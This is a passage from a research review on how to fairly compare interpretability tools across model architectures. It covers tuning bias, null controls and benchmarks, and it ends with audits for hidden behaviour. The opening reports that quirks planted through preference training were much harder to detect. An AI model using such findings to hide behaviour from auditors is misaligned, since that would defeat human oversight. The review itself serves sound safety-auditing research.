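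The activation oracle's accuracy also depended heavily on how the test models were trained. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that Szablewski and colleagues trained directly, but only 10.8% of the time when they built the quirk into the original preference training. They also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Accuracy averaged 16.3% on students of the directly trained models and 5.6% on students whose teacher had learned from preference pairs. The researchers suggest that models given a quirk after their original training are easier to read partly because the data used to train them has an unnatural style, which students don't pick up from a teacher's ordinary answers.

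No training method was consistently the easiest to detect. The ranking varied by quirk and tool, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had found to hide quirks, had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle on OLMo, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences, because shuffling the training data barely changed the scores. But the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which their tools rarely found in any version.

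These results make it harder to blame architecture when a tool works on one model and fails on another. If one of the five models in the table had been recurrent, readers might have attributed its score to recurrence. Most cross-model studies use released models whose training differs in many ways, as with RWKV-v5 and Llama 2, or the two EfficientViT models and the other image classifiers. The comparison of Mamba with BTLM is stronger because both were trained on the same data.

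The Lottery results are limited because the models are small, and a quirk added in a short burst of training may be stored differently from abilities acquired throughout training. The models were also matched on how often each quirk appeared, so they could still differ in other behaviour. But synthetic images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier to use than those from the ordinary version, which shows that training can change a tool's results without any planted behaviour.

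### What the cross-model studies tuned

The table lists what the main cross-model studies adjusted separately for each model.

| Study | Tool | Settings chosen for each model | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | Heatmaps | None, with Grad-CAM at each network's customary layer | Convention |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Function vectors | Layer, number of heads, strength | The reported scores |
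| Da Silva and colleagues | Task vectors | Layer | The reported scores |
| Da Silva and colleagues | DoLa | Candidate layers, then the cutoff α | The reported scores |
| Paulo and colleagues | Steering of recurrent models | Layer | The largest effect, which they reported |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Carried refusal direction | Strength, and depth for one model | The new model's own labelled direction |
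| *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* | Jacobian lens | Number of opening tokens to skip | All three values reported |
| Young | Dictionary for the recurrent state | None on Qwen3.5-4B | Settings from the smaller Qwen model |

Choosing a tool's settings by the same scores that are then reported makes the tool look better than it is. For a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, Da Silva and colleagues tried 64 combinations of function vector settings with the original settings and 2,048 in the full search. Suppose that every combination has a true accuracy of 50%. With 50 test items, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 64 combinations would look about 17 points too good on average, and the best of 2,048 about 24, so luck could give the full search an extra 7 points or so. The true figure is probably smaller, because all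 the combinations were tested on the same word pairs and their errors were correlated.

### Conclusions that could change

Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is among the least secure results, since nobody searched for a better layer. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to how evenly the last layer spreads information over the image. If they are right, an earlier layer might give a better heatmap. This is far from certain, because Grad-CAM's designers found that shallower layers gave worse heatmaps on convolutional networks, but it would be easy to test.

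The benchmark's other scores also depend on how they were computed. To save time, Nishankar and colleagues ran their first faithfulness metric with 20 random deletions per image instead of the software's default of 100, and they limit their conclusion about the metric to that configuration. Their stability scores are averages, which a few extreme images can inflate. They list Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 among the worst cases and recommend using medians there, so the 90-fold loss of stability reported for that method probably overstates the loss for a typical image.

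Young's dictionary failed on Qwen3.5-4B and function vectors failed on Mamba-2, but other settings could also change these results, because the researchers tried few or no alternatives on those models. The ranking of function vectors and task vectors is also uncertain because the two were not tuned equally. Task vectors depend heavily on the choice of layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that they often worked well at the best layer but poorly on average across layers.

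Which models a study includes can affect its result. Armstrong and colleagues left Gemma-2-27B out of their test of refusal removal because removing the model's own refusal direction made all its answers repetitive. They adopted this exclusion rule after the main experiment. Including the model lowers average recovery with task prompts from 82% to 75%, which doesn't change their conclusion.

### Conclusions that tuning probably wouldn't change

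Choosing settings on the reported scores favours the tool, so failures that remain are more convincing. Examples are the function vectors that stayed below half of the five-example accuracy after the full search, and DoLa's lack of benefit on most models. Da Silva and colleagues tried only nine of the 24 possible combinations of DoLa's settings, because they chose the candidate layers with α fixed at 0.1 and then varied α. But the results were very similar for all sets of candidate layers, so the other combinations would probably not have helped.

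Reporting the largest effect across layers, as Paulo and colleagues did for steering, also exaggerates effects. This is unlikely to explain why Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM, because Mamba has about twice as many layers as a transformer of similar size, which if anything gave it more chances to show a large effect.

Tuning doesn't explain why refusal directions carried from one model to another work. Armstrong and colleagues chose the strength and depth that suited the new model's own direction, which should favour that direction over the carried one. But their choice makes carrying look easier than it would be in practice. Someone with only the carried direction would have to find a suitable depth and strength, and at the default depth Qwen2.5-72B would have shown no effect at any strength. They could search by checking when the model starts to refuse harmless requests, but that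 takes extra runs.

The failed test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 is an intermediate case. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tried skipping 0, 16 and 32 opening tokens, and the lens's results in early layers improved with each increase, so skipping more than 32 might have helped further. But by the post's estimate, even the best version's typical rank for the right token was roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens's, which had no settings to tune.

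Changing the metric didn't help the Jacobian lens either. Both lenses add the same bias to their scores, which favours common words. Removing it worsened the logit lens's rank in the first layer from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The logit lens may also be unusually hard to beat on GPT-2. According to the post, the tuned lens's designers tested an improved lens on four small models, and it clearly beat the logit lens only on OPT-125m.

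Finally, tuning can't help where a tool is undefined, as attention rollout is on Swin. Nishankar and colleagues left results blank for the kinds of attention that the AttnLRP software doesn't cover. If they had let the software fall back on generic rules, a low score might have reflected the wrong algorithm instead of a failure to transfer.

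## How should a comparison across models be designed?

A fair comparison tests a tool on model families that weren't used to design it. It runs the tool once with the published settings and once after equal tuning on every model, and checks each score against a control that should fail. None of the main cross-model studies does all of this, but most of the steps already appear in optimizer research or in individual interpretability papers.

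### The claim and the models

Researchers should first state which kind of transfer they are testing, because this determines what they may change on the new model. If they claim that a procedure transfers, they may refit everything. If they claim that the published settings transfer, they may compute a new steering vector but must keep the old layer and strength. If they carry a tool over, they may fit a map between the models but should use the new model's labels only for scoring. To test whether an earlier finding holds in a new model, they need a tool that is known to work there. Otherwise, if they find no induction heads, for example, they can't tell whether the model lacks them or the tool missed them.

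A comparison also needs a rule for how far a tool may adapt to each model. Dahl and colleagues wrote one for optimizers in AlgoPerf. An entry may run different code for convolutional layers, but it shouldn't depend on the model being a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Similarly, an interpretability tool could include one procedure for attention and another for recurrence, but not a list of layers that work well in particular models. If researchers check results on Mamba while writing the recurrent procedure, Mamba becomes a development model, and they need to test on another recurrent model, such as RWKV.

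A comparison should hold out whole model families because models in a family usually share training data, a tokenizer and many design details. For example, steering refusal three quarters of the way up the layers worked well in the three Qwen2.5 models but poorly in every Llama model. Someone who developed the method on two of the Qwen2.5 models and tested it on the third would have concluded that this depth is good everywhere.

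To attribute a gap in a tool's scores to architecture, researchers need models that differ in little else. Ideally the models would have the same size, training text and chat training, as Mamba and BTLM nearly do. Such pairs are rare, so a study should also include models that share an architecture but differ in training. If a tool's score differs by 0.10 between two transformers, a difference of 0.08 between a transformer and a recurrent model is weak evidence that recurrence affects the tool.

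### Two runs of the same tool

In the first arm, researchers run the tool on every model with the tool's published settings. This shows what users get if they follow the original paper. In the second arm, researchers try the same number of settings on every model, drawn from the same ranges. The table shows a hypothetical result.

| | Development model | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
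| After equal tuning | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

Tuning raises the new model's score by 0.24 and the development model's by 0.02, so 0.22 of the original gap came from settings. If the researchers had retuned only the new model, they would have compared 0.74 with 0.80 and understated the gap as 0.06. The remaining 0.08 may not come from the architecture. The tool may rely on an assumption that is false of the new model, the tuning ranges may suit the development model better, or the difference may be noise.

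Researchers should choose the search ranges as carefully as the number of tries. Teja S and colleagues recommend that an optimizer's designers specify its search space. Designers of interpretability tools could do the same, using units that make sense on any model, such as relative depth instead of a layer number, or a share of the heads instead of a count. A search limited to 16 heads would have missed the working function vectors in Mistral, however many tries it used. Relative depth also helps give each model the same number of tries. Searching every layer takes 80 tries on an 80-layer model but only 32 on a 32-layer model, whereas researchers can draw 20 relative depths for each.

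The gap can depend on the number of tries. A gap of 0.08 after 20 tries might have been 0.20 after two, so researchers should plot the expected best score against the number of tries for each model. They should also report computing time. Testing another steering strength only requires generating more text, but each sparse autoencoder trained in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours on one GPU, so 20 tries on one model would take about 240 hours.

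Steering can be compared across a range of strengths instead of at one best value. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out that the same nominal strength means different things for different methods, so they plotted each method's success against the relative distance it moved the activations. They tested lenses, probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors on four language models, and found that the methods' effectiveness varied between models. Comparing whole curves is safer than comparing results at one matched distance, because models also differ in how far their activations must be moved, as steering with the refusal direction showed.

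### Choosing settings on separate data

Suppose that all 32 layers of a model are equally good places to apply a tool, and that each layer's measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is about the noise from 400 test items at 80% accuracy. On average, the highest of the 32 scores will be about 0.04 above the true value. With 80 layers, it will be about 0.05 above. Choosing the best layer therefore gives the deeper model a small unfair advantage and inflates both models' tuned scores relative to the untuned ones. In the imaginary example, this effect alone could explain the development model's rise from 0.80 to 0.82. As in the function-vector search, shared test items would make the real bias smaller.

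Choosing the layer on one set of data and scoring it on another removes the bias. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark, uses a similar split to choose steering strength. It tries 14 strengths, picks the best on five of the ten instructions for each concept, and scores it on the other five. AlgoPerf (Dahl and colleagues) similarly selects the setting that reaches a validation target fastest, then measures how long that setting took to reach a separate test target.

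When data are scarce, researchers can rotate which part they hold out for scoring. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, generated 20 responses at each of 20 steering strengths. They divided the responses into four parts, chose the strength on three and scored it on the fourth. They repeated the process ten times with new divisions.

Reporting a method's average score over layers alongside its score at its best layer is also useful, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) do in *MIB*, a benchmark for tools that locate mechanisms. One of its tests is to find where Gemma-2-2B represents the answer to easy science questions. A method that learns new directions from labelled examples averaged 88% over layers, and a method that selects from the model's existing dimensions averaged 82%. At their best layers, the second method scored higher, with 99% against 94%. The better method therefore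 depends on whether the user can find the best layer.

### Controls that ought to fail

A tool can score well on a model for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. To measure how well it can score this way, researchers need to run null controls on every model and tune them as much as the tool. If they pick the best of 32 layers for a steering vector but test a random direction at only one layer, the steering vector gets an advantage of about 0.04 from luck alone.

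For directions, Armstrong and colleagues used three controls, all with the same length as the carried direction:

- **A random direction** shows what any push of that size does.
- **A random direction at right angles to the model's own** rules out a chance overlap with the direction that works.
- **A random direction from the original model, carried through the map**, shows whether the map turns any input into something effective.

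The third control matters because a map fitted to activations may send most inputs towards the directions in which the new model's activations vary most. Pushing activations along those directions could change the model's behaviour whichever tool was used.

For attribution maps, the standard control is a network with random weights, which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. For a linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation. In a deep network, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time. In a second test, they compared the heatmaps with those from a network trained on shuffled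 labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, failed because their heatmaps did not depend on the weights or the training labels.

The choice of images can affect the result of this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The choice likely matters because, when an image has only one prominent object, trained and random networks can both produce heatmaps that follow its edges. Researchers comparing models should therefore use the same images for every control and include some with competing objects.

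Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoder features from random transformers often scored about as well as features from trained ones. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. To score a feature, they had a language model describe what activates it, then use the description to judge whether the words highlighted in new text were ones that activate it.

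The autoencoders may still have been right about the random networks. A random network receives the same vector every time a given word appears, so detectors for single words can exist in it. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference.

The random control networks scored clearly lower than the trained models at the smallest Pythia sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with size for both, so someone who compared raw scores between a small model and a large one could mistake part of the rise for better transfer. How the weights are randomised also matters. Networks given new random weights that matched the typical size of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia did before training.

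Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or required its directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and trained the rest. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The baseline with the 0.8 limit is less random than it sounds, because a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point. Even so, these scores differ too little between good and bad autoencoders to support fine comparisons between models.

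### Models with known mechanisms

To test whether a tool has found the right mechanism, researchers need models whose mechanism they already know, because null controls only show whether a score is meaningful. One way to get such a model is to compile a short program into a transformer's weights, but the result is unrealistic because most of the weights are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used such programs to train more natural networks. During training, they repeatedly ran two inputs and copied part of the network's activations from one run to the other. They trained the network to change its output as the program would if the copied part had a counterpart in the program, and to keep its output unchanged if it didn't. They added the second requirement to an older method, under which supposedly irrelevant parts could still influence the output. *InterpBench*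 contains 86 small transformers with known circuits.

In a comparison of circuit-finding tools on 16 of these models, a tool that removes connections and measures the effect clearly beat one that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which was better. A fast gradient-based approximation did poorly, but a version that averages several gradients did about as well as the best tool.

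However, the way researchers build such models may favour some tools. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly from being trained to perfect accuracy, which could explain some of the gradient-based tools' poor results. The models are also tiny, perform one task each, and are all transformers. A matching set of recurrent models, trained to follow the same programs, would be especially useful. If a tool found the circuit in the transformer but not in its recurrent counterpart, we could rule out that the recurrent model lacked the mechanism.

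Korznikov and colleagues also tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. When all features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them and the others almost none. So a tool's success can depend on an assumption about how common the features are, which nobody can check directly in a real model.

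### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw scores from two models may not be comparable even after equal tuning, because one model may be easier to score well on. Researchers can correct for this by placing each score between its null and a ceiling:

scaled score = (score − null) / (ceiling − null).

In the imaginary example, the tuned tool scored 0.82 on the development model and 0.74 on the new one. Suppose a random direction scores 0.50 on the development model and 0.42 on the new one, and the best scores anyone could expect are 0.90 and 0.82. On both models, the tool then covers 0.32 of the 0.40 between the random score and the best score, so both scaled scores are 0.80 and the remaining gap disappears.

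The recovery measure for carried directions has this form, with the new model's own tool as the ceiling. In MIB, the null is the model with every component replaced, and the ceiling is the intact model. Da Silva and colleagues divided by accuracy with five examples in the prompt, which makes that accuracy the ceiling and zero the null. The choice of ceiling affects what the result means, and the ratio becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the null. Researchers should therefore always report the raw scores too.

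Scaling can't fix a metric that responds to irrelevant properties of a model. In image-deletion tests, the model's confidence is one such property, so Hesse and colleagues used a rank-based score. They note that an earlier study instead tested only the 250 images each model classified most confidently, but those images may not be typical.

The uncertainty should reflect the number of models. The 110 pairs that Armstrong and colleagues tested come from only 11 models, so they are not independent. With the general map, most of the variation in refusal came from the target, the model receiving the direction, so the ten pairs that share a target tended to have similar results. Armstrong and colleagues therefore drew models at random with replacement and weighted each pair by the number of times its source was drawn multiplied by the number of times its target was drawn. If the source was drawn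 twice and the target three times, the pair counted six times. Repeating this many times gives a range for the average.

These ranges were two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs, probably because pairs with the same receiving model give overlapping information. If the receiving model explained all the variation, 110 pairs would carry only as much information as 11 observations, and the correct range would be √10, or about 3.2, times wider. Running more random seeds doesn't help much, since it adds no models. Resampling whole families would be stricter still, though five families would give a very rough estimate. A study with one transformer and one recurrent model has only one example of each architecture, so no statistical method can separate the effect of architecture from the effect of those two particular models.

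### What the existing benchmarks do

| Benchmark | Models | Treatment of settings |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | 86 small transformers with known circuits | Scores cover a range of thresholds or penalties |
| MIB | Four language models and one model with a known circuit | Separate data for tuning, and circuit scores averaged over ten sizes |
| AxBench | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two layers each | Separate tuning for each tool, with strength chosen on half the instructions |
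| SAEBench | Mainly Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, one layer each | Autoencoders trained with many dictionary sizes and sparsities |

MIB comes closest to the protocol. It has training and validation data, a public test set, a private test set and random circuits as a control. It averages scores over circuit sizes so that nobody has to tune the size, although the formula gives 80% of the weight to circuits with more than a fifth of the model's connections. But the private test set contains new examples and no new models. Entrants also submit circuits rather than the code that found them, so the organisers can't run a method on an unfamiliar model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants later improved MIB's circuit scores, for example by combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects. The private test can show whether these improvements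 hold on new examples, but not whether they hold on other models.

MIB also illustrates why equal budgets matter. It tested a slow method that measures the effect of every connection directly. On a task about who received an object, the circuits this method found in GPT-2 were the closest to the full model's behaviour, with a distance of 0.02. On Qwen-2.5 the distance was 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best method and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given the method too few examples because it takes so long to run. Without a test at equal budgets, we can't tell whether the method itself transfers badly.

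AxBench has strict rules for tuning but covers only two models, both from one family. Its best-known result is that sparse autoencoders steer poorly, scoring 0.165 out of 2 on average, compared with 0.239 for a simple difference of averages and 0.894 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen later brought autoencoders from the same public collection close to the level of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, mainly by using tagged forum posts to match features to concepts. This suggests that much of the poor score came from the automatic labels, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. However, the new procedure removed features that had little effect on the output and then kept only the 50 best-matched feature-concept pairs, so it may also have selected concepts that are easy to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen developed the procedure at layer 32 and held out layer 17 for testing, which is a small-scale version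 of holding out a model.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight metrics. They recommend comparing designs over a range of sparsities, because many scores depend so strongly on sparsity that, at a single value, its effect can look like an advantage of one design.

None of these benchmarks keeps any models secret from tool designers. AlgoPerf's organisers publish three variants of each task and draw one at random for the test only after every entry is final. An interpretability benchmark could similarly announce a pool of model families, including recurrent and hybrid ones, collect the tools as code, and then draw the test models.

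### Where the analogy with tuning breaks down

Optimizer researchers can tune on validation loss, which is close to what they want to improve, but interpretability researchers often have no such score. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary and one active entry at a time could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly and explain nothing. In their tests, a design with nested dictionaries did slightly worse than others on the usual measures of reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. Giving every design the same budget to improve reconstruction would have been fair, but it could still have favored a design that was worse at separating concepts.

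Tuning on a weak score can even do harm. When someone trimmed the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 until it beat the logit lens, the winning version mostly returned commas and other filler. Before using a score for tuning, researchers should check that it clearly separates the tool from its null controls on each model. If no score passes, the second arm of the comparison means little, and it is better to report results for a range of settings without choosing a winner.

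A safety auditor looking for hidden behaviour in a new model doesn't know what the behaviour is, and so has no labelled examples to tune on. In the imaginary comparison, the auditor would get the 0.50 from the published settings, not the 0.74 from tuning. The untuned arm is therefore the main result for audits, and the tuned arm shows only what the tool could do for someone who already knew what the behaviour was. Trying many settings and looking for something suspicious can't replace tuning on labelled examples, because with enough tries even a harmless model may produce an alarming output. The auditor would have to run the same search on a model known to be harmless to see how often that happens.

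The auditor could instead train a known quirk into a copy of the model, tune the tool to find it, and apply the same settings to the original. The copy has the same architecture as the original and nearly the same weights. But in experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the layer that best revealed a quirk depended on how they had planted it, so settings tuned on a planted quirk may miss a natural one.

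A third arm, between no tuning and tuning with labels, could use a fixed rule to set an interpretability tool's layer or strength from unlabelled text alone, similar to the self-tuning optimizers in AlgoPerf. Armstrong and colleagues did part of this when they scaled steering strength to each model's activations. If such a rule raised the new model's score from 0.50 to 0.65, an auditor could rely on that improvement, provided the designers had fixed the rule before they saw the new model.
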